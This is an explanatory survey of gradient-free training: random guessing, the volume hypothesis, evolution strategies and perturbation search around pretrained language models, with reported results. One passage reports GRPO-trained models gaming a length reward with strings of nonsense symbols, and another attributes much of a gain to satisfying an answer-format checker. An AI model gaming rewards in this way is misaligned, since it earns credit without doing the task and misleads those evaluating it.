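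Schmidhuber and colleagues concluded that solutions to many of these benchmarks were dense in weight space, so success on them was weak evidence for a new training method. They recommended trying guessing first on any new benchmark to check whether it is too easy. They also wrote that they would never use guessing in realistic applications, because these need either many free parameters or precise weights, which makes guessing "completely infeasible". In one of their examples, the network must remember a particular event among many others. Each event has its own input unit, so there are too many input weights to guess. Long short-term memory (LSTM), the recurrent design that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced, can learn such tasks by gradient descent.

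On these small tasks, guessing found networks that classified at least 99 per cent of the new sequences correctly. Schmidhuber and colleagues explained that guessing usually hits flat regions because they are large. In these regions, the error is low and hardly changes when the weights change.

### What a typical fitting network computes

Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so many different settings fit the data, including some that are useless on new data. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) studied a small image classifier of this kind. According to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, its parameters can be set so that it classifies every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly. Ordinary training does not end at such settings, and the usual explanation is that stochastic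 gradient descent has an implicit bias towards settings that generalise well.

The volume hypothesis, proposed by Chiang and colleagues, attributes good generalisation to the network's architecture instead. The volume of a group of settings is the probability that a randomly drawn setting belongs to the group, given that it fits the training data. According to the hypothesis, settings that generalise well have a much larger volume than those that do not, so any reasonable method that fits the data will probably find one that generalises well.

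A single hard-threshold unit is small enough to calculate the volumes exactly. It has two inputs that are 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. Suppose the three parameters come from the same normal distribution with mean zero, and the training data consist of two examples, (0,0) and (0,1), both with target 0. Four functions fit:

| Function | Share of all draws | Share of draws that fit |
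|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 27.7% | 73.9% |
| x₁ | 4.8% | 12.8% |
| x₁ and not x₂ | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1.5% | 3.9% |

Guessing stops after 2.7 draws on average, because 37.5 per cent of all draws fit. It finds the true function about three times out of four if that function is "always 0", but one time in 25 if it is "x₁ and x₂". The volume hypothesis therefore depends on real tasks as well as on networks, because it requires that the functions people want to learn are among those that random settings compute often.

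There is some evidence that random settings favour simple functions. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), Pérez and colleagues found in 2019 that the probability of drawing a function falls roughly exponentially with the length of its shortest description. Pakman and colleagues regard this simplicity bias as the more basic explanation. Whether a network generalises well depends on the test data, so the claim that generalising settings have a large volume is partly a claim about the task.

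Mingard and colleagues made a related claim about gradient descent itself in 2021. They argued that stochastic gradient descent behaves roughly like random sampling, so that it ends at a function f that fits the training data S with a probability of about

P(f)/P(S)

where P(f) is the chance that one random draw computes f and P(S) is the chance that a draw fits S. In the example, training would then end at "always 0" in 27.7/37.5, or 74 per cent, of runs. If this were accurate, gradient descent would be a fast way to do what guessing does slowly. But the argument uses strong assumptions, including infinitely wide networks, and Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that it does not apply to practical ones.

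An earlier experiment also suggested that the choice of training method matters little. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports training a standard image classifier with 11 gradient methods and two that do not use gradients. Every method produced a network that did far better on new data than a linear model.

### Guess and check on images

Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a method they called "guess and check". They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the networks that classified all the training images correctly. They used a version of LeNet, an image classifier from the 1990s, with more than 10,000 parameters. The networks had to tell apart two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, given 2 to 32 training images.

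For larger training sets and more classes, guessing would have taken too long, so they used two gradient-free local searches. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random settings near the best one so far. They reported that all these methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent, and that larger networks did better. According to the slides, the larger experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis, because a local search does not sample fairly from the settings that fit the training data.

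In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights of a layer doubles the output but leaves every classification the same. Scaling up the weights of a network that already classifies the training data correctly can therefore make its training loss as low as one likes without improving it. To remove this effect, Chiang and colleagues divided the output by the size of each layer's weights, and then compared guessed and trained networks with similar adjusted losses. According to the slides, stochastic gradient descent does much better when networks are not grouped by loss, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

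Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and found two problems with it. The first concerns the starting weights for gradient descent. Weights between −1 and 1 produce large outputs in this network. As soon as all the training images are on the correct side, the loss is almost zero, the gradient nearly vanishes and training stops with the decision boundary still close to some images. Practitioners normally use Kaiming initialisation, which scales the starting weights to the size of each layer. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and 2,000 networks for each method, the average test accuracies were:

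| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, weights from −1 to 1 | 83.6% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, better starting weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights does not affect guessing, so the better starting weights help only gradient descent. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted the data, and further training improved the test accuracy in almost every case. The weight settings that gradient descent reaches must therefore be a small and unusually good part of all those that fit the data.

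The adjusted loss caused the other problem. Chiang and colleagues measured a layer's size by the square root of the sum of its squared weights. By this measure, a layer that copies 4 signals has size 2 and one that copies 100 signals has size 10, although neither amplifies anything. Losses adjusted this way therefore cannot be compared between narrow and wide networks. When Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by its steepest slope with respect to the input, as measured on the training and test images, the trend reversed, and wider guessed networks did worse than narrower ones with the same adjusted loss.

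Measured by average test accuracy, without adjustment, wider networks did better when trained by gradient descent but about the same when found by random guessing. This held for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, with one slight exception on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random draw fits the training data also stayed the same as the networks widened. The intrinsic-dimension experiments left open how extra width affects a search by guessing. On small image tasks, it neither helps nor hurts, although it adds many dimensions to the set of solutions.

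With random guessing, deeper networks were less likely to fit the training images, and those that did were less accurate on new ones. Results from gradient descent also stayed the same or got worse with depth, so Peleg and Hein attribute this effect to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well when there is plenty of data.

All of these experiments used at most 32 images because the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. A function that labelled images by coin flips would fit 16 of them once in 65,536 tries and 32 of them once in 4.3 billion. Random networks don't label images by coin flips, but the number of guesses Peleg and Hein needed also grew exponentially.

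### Larger training sets

Pakman and colleagues found a way to study typical networks that fit their training data, without guessing at random until one fits. They used three convolutional networks with between 75,958 and 151,862 weights, each of which could only be 1 or −1, and trained them on up to 600 images in ten classes. Guessing the labels at random would get all 600 right once in 10^600 tries, on average.

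Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, estimates how many of the 2^N settings of N weights have a given training accuracy and a given test accuracy. It keeps an estimate g for each combination of the two accuracies, starting with 1 everywhere, and walks through the settings:

1. Flip a few weights at random, typically three to nine, and calculate the new accuracies.
2. Move to the new setting with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if that ratio is above 1.
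3. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor that starts at about 2.7.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, reduce the factor and continue until it is almost exactly 1.

Common combinations acquire large estimates, which push the walk towards rare ones. The walk visits all combinations equally often only when the estimates match the true relative numbers. Pakman and colleagues limited the walk to settings that misclassified at most five training images and to a ten-point range of test accuracies. The settings that fitted every training image were so concentrated around one test accuracy that a randomly chosen one would almost certainly score close to it. The table compares that accuracy with the results of gradient descent for the smallest network.

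| Data | Training images | Typical fitting network | Full-batch gradient descent | Minibatch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

In most of Pakman and colleagues' comparisons, the gap between gradient descent and a typical network that fits the training data narrowed as the training set grew. They conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data increases.

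The trend is less clear when the methods are compared by the ratio of their test errors instead of the gap in their accuracy. With 30 digit images for training, the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many test errors as the network trained by full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The accuracy gap has to narrow as both methods approach 100 per cent, so the digit results do not show that guessing would catch up.

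Here, the network with twice as many hidden units had better typical accuracy than the smallest one in five of the six comparisons, whereas Peleg and Hein had found no benefit from width. Pakman and colleagues think such differences come from the particular networks and datasets.

Other work found that typical networks that fit the training data do better than trained ones. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports that their test accuracy was much higher than that of typically trained networks and rose with depth. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) reports that high-entropy states, the kinds of setting that occupy the most volume, generally do better than those that stochastic gradient descent reaches, and that the advantage was greater in narrower networks. The first version of that study, from 2025, describes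 networks of up to one million parameters. Pakman and colleagues suggest that these results disagree with Peleg and Hein's because they come from much larger training sets. Their own experiments cover only training set sizes in between, and the typical network does not outperform the trained one at any of them.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, studied how the amount of data affects the region of low loss around a trained network. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 1 per cent of them, yet training on only that 1 per cent never produces a network as good. They measured the region around each network by moving away from it in 500 random directions. When the loss was computed on the small dataset, networks trained on little data had much larger regions than those trained on more. When it was computed on more data, nearly all the regions shrank,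 but those of the poor networks shrank faster, so those of the good networks became relatively large.

They also trained networks on correctly labelled images plus some wrongly labelled ones. These networks fitted the original images but did badly on new ones, and their regions were much smaller, usually even when the wrong labels amounted to only 3 per cent of the original images. This supports the volume hypothesis for images. In two other tasks, separating the arms of a spiral and arithmetic with remainders, training sometimes found networks in smaller regions than those of networks trained on more data. Scherlis and Belrose showed that averages over random directions can miss nearly all of a region's volume, so Fan and colleagues compare only relative sizes. Many small regions may also have a larger total volume than one big region.

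These methods are far too slow to be a practical way of training. The longest of Pakman and colleagues' runs took 645 hours on several GPUs in parallel, for a network that gradient descent can train in minutes.

### Why guessing could generalise without ever finishing

The number of guesses and the number of examples depend very differently on solution density. Let p be the probability that one random draw computes exactly the true function. Guessing stops at such a draw if it has not stopped earlier, so it makes at most 1/p draws on average. Now consider a network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of all inputs. It classifies n independent examples correctly with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). The chance that guessing stops at such a bad network is therefore at most

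e^(−εn)/p

To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

n = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples. Suppose p is 10^(−1,000). About 46,000 examples are enough to be 99 per cent sure of an error rate below 5 per cent, although finding the network may take up to 10^1,000 draws. The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. A search that would outlast the universe can thus still have good guarantees for the network it would end with, though for a language model, even one as small as Pythia 31M, such a search is entirely hypothetical.

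The value of p is larger than the number of parameters suggests. Suppose a small "teacher" network with five units per layer computes the true function, and the network to be guessed has 1,000 units per layer. For simplicity, suppose also that each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. A weight matrix between two of the wide layers has a million entries. To copy the teacher, five units in the next layer need the teacher's 25 weights, and their other 4,975 incoming weights must be 0 so that the remaining units cannot affect them. The other 995,000 weights can take any value, because the signals they carry never reach the output.

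With five such matrices, only 25,000 of the five million weights have to be drawn correctly, so p is at least 3^(−25,000), or about 10^(−12,000). By the formula, about 550,000 examples then guarantee an error rate below 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. If all five million weights had to be correct, the formula would require 110 million examples.

According to *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026), Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that random networks that fit the training data generalise for this reason. Their proof for networks of any depth requires weights from a finite list of values. With continuous weights, the probability that any given weight is exactly 0 is zero, so the set of exact copies has zero volume.

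Madhow and Wang removed this restriction in October 2026 for ReLU networks whose weights are uniform between −M and M. They switch the extra units off instead of cutting them off with zeros. Each extra unit gets a bias close to −M and tiny weights from the units that copy the teacher, so its weighted sum is negative and its output is 0. The weights between extra units, and those leading out of them, can then take any value. The copied weights can also vary within an interval short enough that the teacher's output hardly changes, so the set of weights that copy the teacher has positive volume.

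For a teacher of width w and depth d inside a network of width W and depth D, they proved that a random fitting network is wrong on a fraction of inputs of order at most

wdWD/n

apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the numbers of inputs and outputs. "Wrong" here means off by more than a chosen tolerance. The extra factor d appears because small changes in the weights can grow from layer to layer, and it is smaller for teachers that resist such changes.

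They also covered wrong labels. If m of the n training labels are wrong, a network that fits the data must reproduce the errors. Madhow and Wang's proof adds a few units to the teacher that produce a narrow spike at each mislabelled example. The enlarged teacher fits all the labels and is still small, so the same counting applies, and the bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n. If a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound is at least on the order of that fraction times W, so with 1 per cent wrong it guarantees nothing once the network has more than about 100 units per layer.

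Madhow and Wang present guessing as a way to isolate the effect of the architecture and say that it "cannot be feasibly implemented". Their theorem shows how many examples are enough for guessing but does not compare it with gradient descent, which could need far fewer.

### Where width hurts guessing and depth helps

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for a simpler model, matrix factorisation. The task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements, such as the values of some of its entries. The model is a product of d weight matrices, with k units in each hidden layer and possibly a nonlinear function between the matrices.

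Suppose an unknown 2 × 2 matrix has rank one, and three of its entries are known to be ½. The rows of a rank-one matrix are multiples of each other, so the fourth entry must also be ½. A learner will find this value if it favours low rank, and otherwise can only guess.

In a two-layer network of width k, each entry of the product of the weight matrices is a sum of k random terms, scaled by 1/√k. As k grows, the four entries come to behave like independent normal random variables, so keeping only the draws in which three entries are close to ½ has no effect on the fourth. Alexander and colleagues proved this for any depth and for activation functions with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh. As the width grows, a guessed network that fits the data does no better on new measurements than a random draw that ignores the data.

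Earlier work had proved that, for two-layer linear networks, gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix at every width, provided the measurements are varied enough. Alexander and colleagues believe they are the first to prove that guessing can generalise worse than gradient descent. Their theorem assumes a fixed threshold for the training loss, and they leave open whether guessing would generalise at each width if the threshold were low enough.

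Depth has the opposite effect in linear networks. Each random matrix in a long product stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply until one direction dominates and the product has almost rank one. In the 2 × 2 example, a deep network whose first three entries are close to ½ will therefore usually have a fourth entry near ½. Alexander and colleagues proved that the chance of a bad guess falls at least as fast as 1/d. They assumed that the true matrix has rank one and norm one, that the measurements are varied enough, and that each draw is rescaled so that the product also has norm one.

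This result is compatible with Peleg and Hein's finding that depth hurts guessing on images. Deep linear networks favour rank-one matrices, and the theorem assumes that the answer is a rank-one matrix, whereas deeper ReLU networks seem to favour more complex functions. The theorem on width is also compatible with Madhow and Wang's bound. Their bound grows with W, so it gives no guarantee when the width increases while the number of examples stays fixed, as in Alexander and colleagues' proof.

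Experiments on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements matched both theorems. Guessing got worse as networks got wider, until it was no better than chance, and improved as they got deeper. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh networks, but less well with leaky ReLU. Alexander and colleagues also tried ordinary ReLU, which sets many entries of the matrices to zero, but guessing needed so many draws to fit the 15 measurements that they had to abandon the experiment.

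## Search without gradients from a trained network (from 2017)

Random guessing discards every failed setting and starts again. Evolution strategies also need only the score of each setting they try, but they use the scores to improve one current setting a little at a time. In 2017, researchers used this method to train networks from random starting weights to play video games and control simulated robots. Since 2025, researchers have applied it, and then plain guessing, to language models already trained with gradient descent.

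### How evolution strategies work

Let F(θ) be the score of a network with parameters θ. The search tries to raise this score, and the loss with its sign reversed would do. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made popular, each step has three parts:

1. Draw n random vectors ε₁, …, εₙ, with every component from a standard normal distribution.
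2. For each one, run a copy of the network with parameters θ + σεᵢ and record its score Fᵢ.
3. Move the current setting to θ + (α/nσ) Σ Fᵢεᵢ.

Here n is the population size, σ sets the size of the perturbations and α is the learning rate. The update moves the parameters towards the perturbations that scored well.

For small σ, a copy's score is approximately F(θ) + σε·∇F. The first term's contribution averages to zero over many draws, and the second gives the random-direction estimate described earlier, whose average is the true gradient. So the step goes uphill on average, without backpropagation.

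When σ is larger, the step follows the slope of a blurred score, which is F averaged over random settings around θ. Blurring helps where the ordinary gradient is useless. Suppose a network has one parameter w and scores 1 if w is positive and 0 otherwise. At w = −0.1 the slope is zero, so gradient descent cannot change w. With σ = 0.1, a copy scores 1 whenever its ε exceeds 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. Only those copies contribute to the sum, and they all increase w. The slope of the blurred score at w = −0.1 is 2.4.

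Salimans and colleagues also tried each perturbation ε together with its opposite, −ε, and replaced the scores with their ranks so that one unusually lucky copy could not dominate a step.

### Games and simulated robots

In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy chooses actions in a game or simulation and receives a reward. Backpropagation can't pass through the game, so the usual solution is a policy-gradient method, which chooses actions partly at random and then makes the actions from successful episodes more likely. Evolution strategies randomly vary the network's parameters instead. The noise in a policy-gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions in an episode, while the noise in evolution strategies doesn't depend on that number. Evolution strategies therefore suit long episodes in which an action may affect the reward only much later.

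Evolution strategies are also easy to spread over many machines. If each machine has the others' random seeds, it can reconstruct every perturbation, so the machines need to exchange only the scores. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated three-dimensional figure to walk in about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

Evolution strategies, run for an hour on 720 cores, did better than the published results of A3C, a standard policy-gradient method, on 23 of 51 Atari games and worse on the other 28. Both methods used about the same amount of network computation, but evolution strategies played about three times as many frames because A3C spends much of its computation on backpropagation. On the simulated robots, evolution strategies needed up to about eight times as much experience as another policy-gradient method on the harder tasks, and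 less on some of the easy ones.

These results concern problems where nobody can calculate the exact gradient. Evolution strategies do badly on problems where backpropagation can calculate it. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), a summary of the same work, reports that estimating the gradient with evolution strategies on handwritten digits could be 1,000 times slower than backpropagation.

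The difficulty of the search depends less on the number of parameters than on something like the intrinsic dimension that Li and colleagues measured. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model with every input listed twice. It has twice as many weights, but the problem is no harder, and evolution strategies behave the same way once the noise and the learning rate are rescaled. On Atari, their larger network did slightly better than their smaller one.

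### A population of 30 for billions of parameters

Developers usually pretrain a language model by gradient descent to predict a huge amount of text, then post-train it for particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning. Before 2025, people had applied evolution strategies only to networks of up to a few million parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to post-train language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, adjusting every parameter.

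They perturbed the model one layer at a time, ran it, then regenerated the same noise from its random seed and subtracted it, so they never had to store a second copy of the model. The population was only 30. The main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 give 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared their method with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation to make well-rewarded answers more likely. All the methods evaluated the same number of training questions. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model solved.

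| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for evolution strategies throughout but tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model. In most cases evolution strategies matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many evaluations.

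In a second test, the reward depended only on how short the answers were. Models trained with GRPO sometimes earned it with short strings of nonsense symbols unless a penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Models trained with evolution strategies did not do this in any run, even without the penalty.

Thirty perturbations sound far too few for 7 billion parameters. The earlier calculation for a random-direction estimate found that its guaranteed gain per step is d + 2 times smaller than gradient descent's, where d is the number of parameters. That calculation assumed the loss might curve strongly in every direction. Suppose instead that it has curvature L in only k directions and none in the rest, and that the gradient lies within those k. If H is the Hessian and g the estimate, the harmful part of a step depends on the average of gᵀHg, which is then

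(k + 2)L‖∇f‖²

The factor is k + 2, regardless of d. With k = 13, it takes about 15 random directions to match one gradient descent step. Noise in the other billions of directions does no harm, because the loss is flat there. Qiu and colleagues suggest that low intrinsic dimension may explain why their small population works, but they did not test this.

Evolution strategies also affect how well a model does when it gets several attempts at a question. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) counted a question as solved if at least one of several sampled answers was right. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, evolution strategies and reinforcement learning typically did equally well with two samples, and evolution strategies did better with more. Given enough samples, the Qwen2.5 models solved more questions before reinforcement learning than after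 it. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning concentrating a model's probability on a narrow range of answers. Evolution strategies kept their advantage on harder maths with models of up to 32 billion parameters.

### A million copies on one GPU

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when many inputs go through the same weight matrix. Evolution strategies give every copy its own matrix, which wastes most of that speed. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, avoid this by building each perturbation from two vectors, a and b. If M is the shared matrix and x the incoming signal, a copy calculates

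(M + σabᵀ)x = Mx + σa(b·x)

The first term uses the same matrix for every copy, so the GPU can process them all together. The second takes only a dot product and a multiplication. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the perturbation needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each perturbation has rank one, but the sum of many can have a higher rank, so a step can still change the matrix in any way.

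The method trained large models more than a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies with large populations. Sarkar and colleagues used it to tune RWKV, a recurrent language model, on Countdown. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for GRPO with the same hardware and time. The two methods did about equally well on Qwen, another family of models. An RWKV model with 14 billion parameters improved from 13 to 30 per cent on the 2024 questions of AIME, a difficult American school competition, after 12 hours of tuning on 32 GPUs.

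They also pretrained a small recurrent network from scratch to predict text one character at a time. It had 6 layers of 256 units, and its weights were all 8-bit integers, which suits evolution strategies because they need no gradients. The network did badly with a population of two, but with a population of 1,048,576 it reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a transformer of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation.

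The largest run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer. The baseline was also weak. It used plain stochastic gradient descent with only 16 sequences per step, and large language models reach less than 1 bit per byte. The experiment shows that evolution strategies can pretrain a small language model when data are scarce and computation is plentiful, but it gives no reason to expect them to replace gradient descent at larger sizes.

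### How common good settings are near a trained network

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, asked what happens if one skips the repeated steps and only guesses, but close to a trained network. They define solution density around pretrained weights θ as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where s is the score on some task, m is the required improvement and every component of ε is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They set σ to 0.001. "Close" is relative here, because the small changes add up over all the parameters. A perturbation of this kind to a model with 7.6 billion parameters has a total length of about 0.001 × √(7.6 × 10⁹), or 87.

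They drew 500 perturbations for each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share that did at least as well as the original model, δ(0), rose with model size from 0 to 64 per cent on GSM8K and from 8 to 60 per cent on Countdown.

A margin of zero is easy to meet because the answers were partly random, so a perturbation with no real effect would match or beat the original about half of the time. Part of the rise may therefore mean only that larger models tolerate noise better. The density also rose steadily with model size for positive margins, such as five percentage points, which is stronger evidence.

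Most of the good perturbations did well on only some tasks. Gan and Isola ranked 500 of them on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and ordering the sentences of a story. Perturbations that ranked high on one task often ranked low on another, and the rankings agreed less in larger models. A pretrained network can thus be at a low point of the average loss over all text while many nearby weight settings do better on any single task.

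To see what produces these surroundings, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves, then drew 1,000 random perturbations of its weights to find one that continued a particular line well. When the starting weights were random, none of the perturbations worked. After pretraining on all the types of curve, the perturbed networks produced many different plausible continuations, some of them close to the line. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the original network was already nearly perfect, and perturbing it did not help. Variety in the pretraining data made the difference in this experiment, but they leave open whether it also explains the result for language models.

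### Five thousand guesses and a vote

Their training method, RandOpt, draws up to 5,000 perturbations, scores each one on 200 training questions and keeps the best 50. To answer a new question, it runs all 50 models and takes the most common answer. The table gives the results, as percentages, for the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems. Gan and Isola aimed to give every training method the same amount of computation.

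| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Python | Story order | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0 | 79.8 | 58.6 | 69.5 | 54.7 | 38.5 |
| Original, 50 votes | 12.8 | 82.5 | 60.8 | 74.5 | 57.3 | 43.2 |
| PPO | 35.3 | 83.1 | 64.1 | 76.3 | 49.0 | 44.7 |
| GRPO | 32.6 | 83.2 | 64.6 | 77.0 | 56.3 | 49.7 |
| Evolution strategies | 55.6 | 85.8 | 61.9 | 77.2 | 64.5 | 52.9 |
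| RandOpt, 50 votes | 58.4 | 87.1 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 56.5 | 42.3 |
| Evolution strategies, 50 votes | 61.9 | 87.9 | 67.7 | 76.3 | 55.0 | 39.8 |

RandOpt beat PPO and GRPO on the mathematical tasks but did no better than GRPO on chemistry or programming. The comparison favours RandOpt, because PPO and GRPO give one answer per question while RandOpt takes a vote among 50. With 50 votes, evolution strategies were ahead on two of the three mathematical tasks. In a separate test on Countdown with a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies each reached about 79 per cent with 50 votes.

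The results for reinforcement learning also vary between studies. In Qiu and colleagues' table, PPO and GRPO barely improved the smallest Qwen model on Countdown. In Gan and Isola's runs with the same model, PPO reached 14.8 per cent and evolution strategies reached 14.9.

RandOpt's one clear advantage is speed, because all the guesses can run in parallel. On 200 GPUs, 2,000 guesses with the 7-billion-parameter model took 3.2 minutes and raised its Countdown accuracy from about 65 to 70 per cent.

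Much of RandOpt's improvement on GSM8K came from formatting. The marking program accepted answers only in a particular format, so a model could solve a problem and still get no credit. Gan and Isola found that, for the 3-billion-parameter model, correctly formatting answers that were already right contributed 19.0 percentage points, about 60 per cent of the gains, and solving problems the original model had got wrong contributed 12.3. RandOpt also lost 0.7 points on questions the original model had answered correctly. A large part of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

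Guessing works here only because gradient descent has already brought the weights close to good solutions. When Gan and Isola started RandOpt from random weights, it stayed near zero at every model size. This is consistent with Scherlis and Belrose's estimate of how unlikely a random start is to land on even a small trained language model. RandOpt also did not help a pretrained model with 0.1 billion parameters, and improvements became large only at about 1.5 billion and above. Gan and Isola don't recommend guessing as a replacement for other training methods, and they suspect that skills far beyond the original model's would again require a structured search.

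### One good model instead of fifty

RandOpt takes a lot of computation to use, because its vote needs 50 answers to every question, each from a different set of weights. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, RandOpt scored 59.7 per cent on MATH-500 with 50 models but only 48.5 with the best one. The original model scored 43.2, and GRPO scored 54.1 with a single answer, so RandOpt's best single model improved on the original by less than half as much as GRPO did.

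Gan and Isola's solution was to train one model on the answers of the 50. On GSM8K, this 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 74.9 per cent, compared with 76.4 for the vote and 58.8 for the original model. The extra training added only about 2 per cent to the training computation, but it uses gradient descent again.

Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, used Bayesian optimisation to look for a better single model with fewer guesses. The method fits a statistical model to the scores so far, predicts the score of any untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is, and uses both to choose what to try next. Because this works only with few dimensions, Cendra and colleagues searched only combinations of 64 random directions in weight space, plus one number for the size of the perturbation.

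They gave their method 200 evaluations and RandOpt 1,000. The table shows the test accuracy (%) of the single best model from each method, averaged over repeated runs.

| Task and model size | Original | RandOpt, 1,000 | Bayesian optimisation, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5 billion | 0.4 | 6.8 | 9.3 |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 12.2 | 14.6 | 15.1 |
| Countdown, 3 billion | 15.5 | 18.9 | 19.7 |
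| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | 43.8 | 44.0 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 61.5 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH-500, 0.5 billion | 30.7 | not reported | 28.6 |
| MATH-500, 1.5 billion | 41.0 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

Bayesian optimisation matched or beat RandOpt in most settings with a fifth of the evaluations. Most of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and only the first difference is clear. One of the ten runs with the largest model found a setting that scored 34.5 per cent on Countdown, far above the average of 19.7 per cent, but Cendra and colleagues could not find that region again.

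On MATH-500 the search overfitted. At both sizes it found the highest scores on the questions it used for selection, but the chosen model did worse than the original on new questions. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky models. Suppose 200 models all have a true accuracy of 60 per cent, and each answers 200 questions with independent luck. Their scores would typically vary by about 3.5 points, and the best would score about 69.5 per cent by chance alone. Real candidates answer the same questions, so their luck is partly shared and the effect is smaller.

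Cendra and colleagues saw this happen in a GSM8K run. As the score on the selection questions rose from about 80 to 88 per cent, the test score did not improve. Using 1,000 selection questions instead of 200 raised the worst run from about 68 to 71 per cent and the best from 71 to 73.5.

### Thirteen numbers

Searching among a few directions works because post-training seems to need very few. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised the GSM8K accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 76 to 91 per cent by training 13 parameters. Tuning all of the model's parameters raised it to about 95 per cent.

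For each weight matrix W, they calculated its strongest input and output directions, V and U, and the strengths Σ that connect them. They then changed the matrix to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v₁₃P₁₃)Vᵀ

The small matrices P are random and fixed, and all the layers share the same 13 numbers v. These numbers therefore adjust how the model combines directions that pretraining had already made important. Training on written solutions instead of rewards reached only 83 per cent with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues think this is because a written solution contains many details that are unrelated to whether it is right.

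Each number has 16 bits, so all 13 take up 26 bytes. Exhaustive search would still be impossible. The number of settings is

2^(13 × 16) = 2^208 ≈ 4 × 10^62

Trying every setting at a million per second would take about 10^49 years, and evaluating each one requires running a large language model on many questions.

A search can succeed with far fewer than 4 × 10^62 evaluations because most settings are nearly identical to their neighbours, which makes the total a poor measure of how rare good settings are. If each of the 13 numbers only had to lie in the right half of its range, one random guess in 2¹³, or 8,192, would succeed, whether the numbers had 16 bits or 32.

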